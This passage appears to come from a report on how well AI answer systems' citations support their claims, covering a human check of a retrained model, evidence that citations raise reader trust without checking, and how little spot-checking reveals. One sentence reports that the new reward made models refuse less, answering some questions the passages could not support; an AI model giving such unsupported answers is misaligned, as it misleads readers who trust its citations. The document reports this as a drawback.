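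Human annotators confirmed part of this result. On 250 questions, they found 24.8% of the sentences from one retrained model unsupported, compared with 33.2% before retraining. In a separate comparison of 75 pairs of answers, they preferred the new version 22 times and the original 12 times, a difference that could be due to chance. One drawback of the new reward was that the models refused less often, even on some questions that the passages couldn't answer.

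### Readers who don't open the links

Readers can judge the sources for themselves only if they look at them, and Seo and colleagues point out that they rarely do. Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and colleagues, who found that the presence of citations significantly increases trust even if readers don't check the sources carefully. This finding is about trust, not how often people click, but it suggests that a bad citation can do harm even if nobody opens it.

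Readers who click only a few links learn little about how often a system's citations are supported. If 90% are supported, someone who opens three at random has a 73% chance of finding nothing wrong. If only 70% are supported, the chance is 34%. A benchmark can detect that difference easily, but a reader could use a system for weeks without noticing it. For people who never click, support alone gives little protection against false claims or bad sources, so a benchmark meant for the general public should report accuracy and source quality alongside the passing share.
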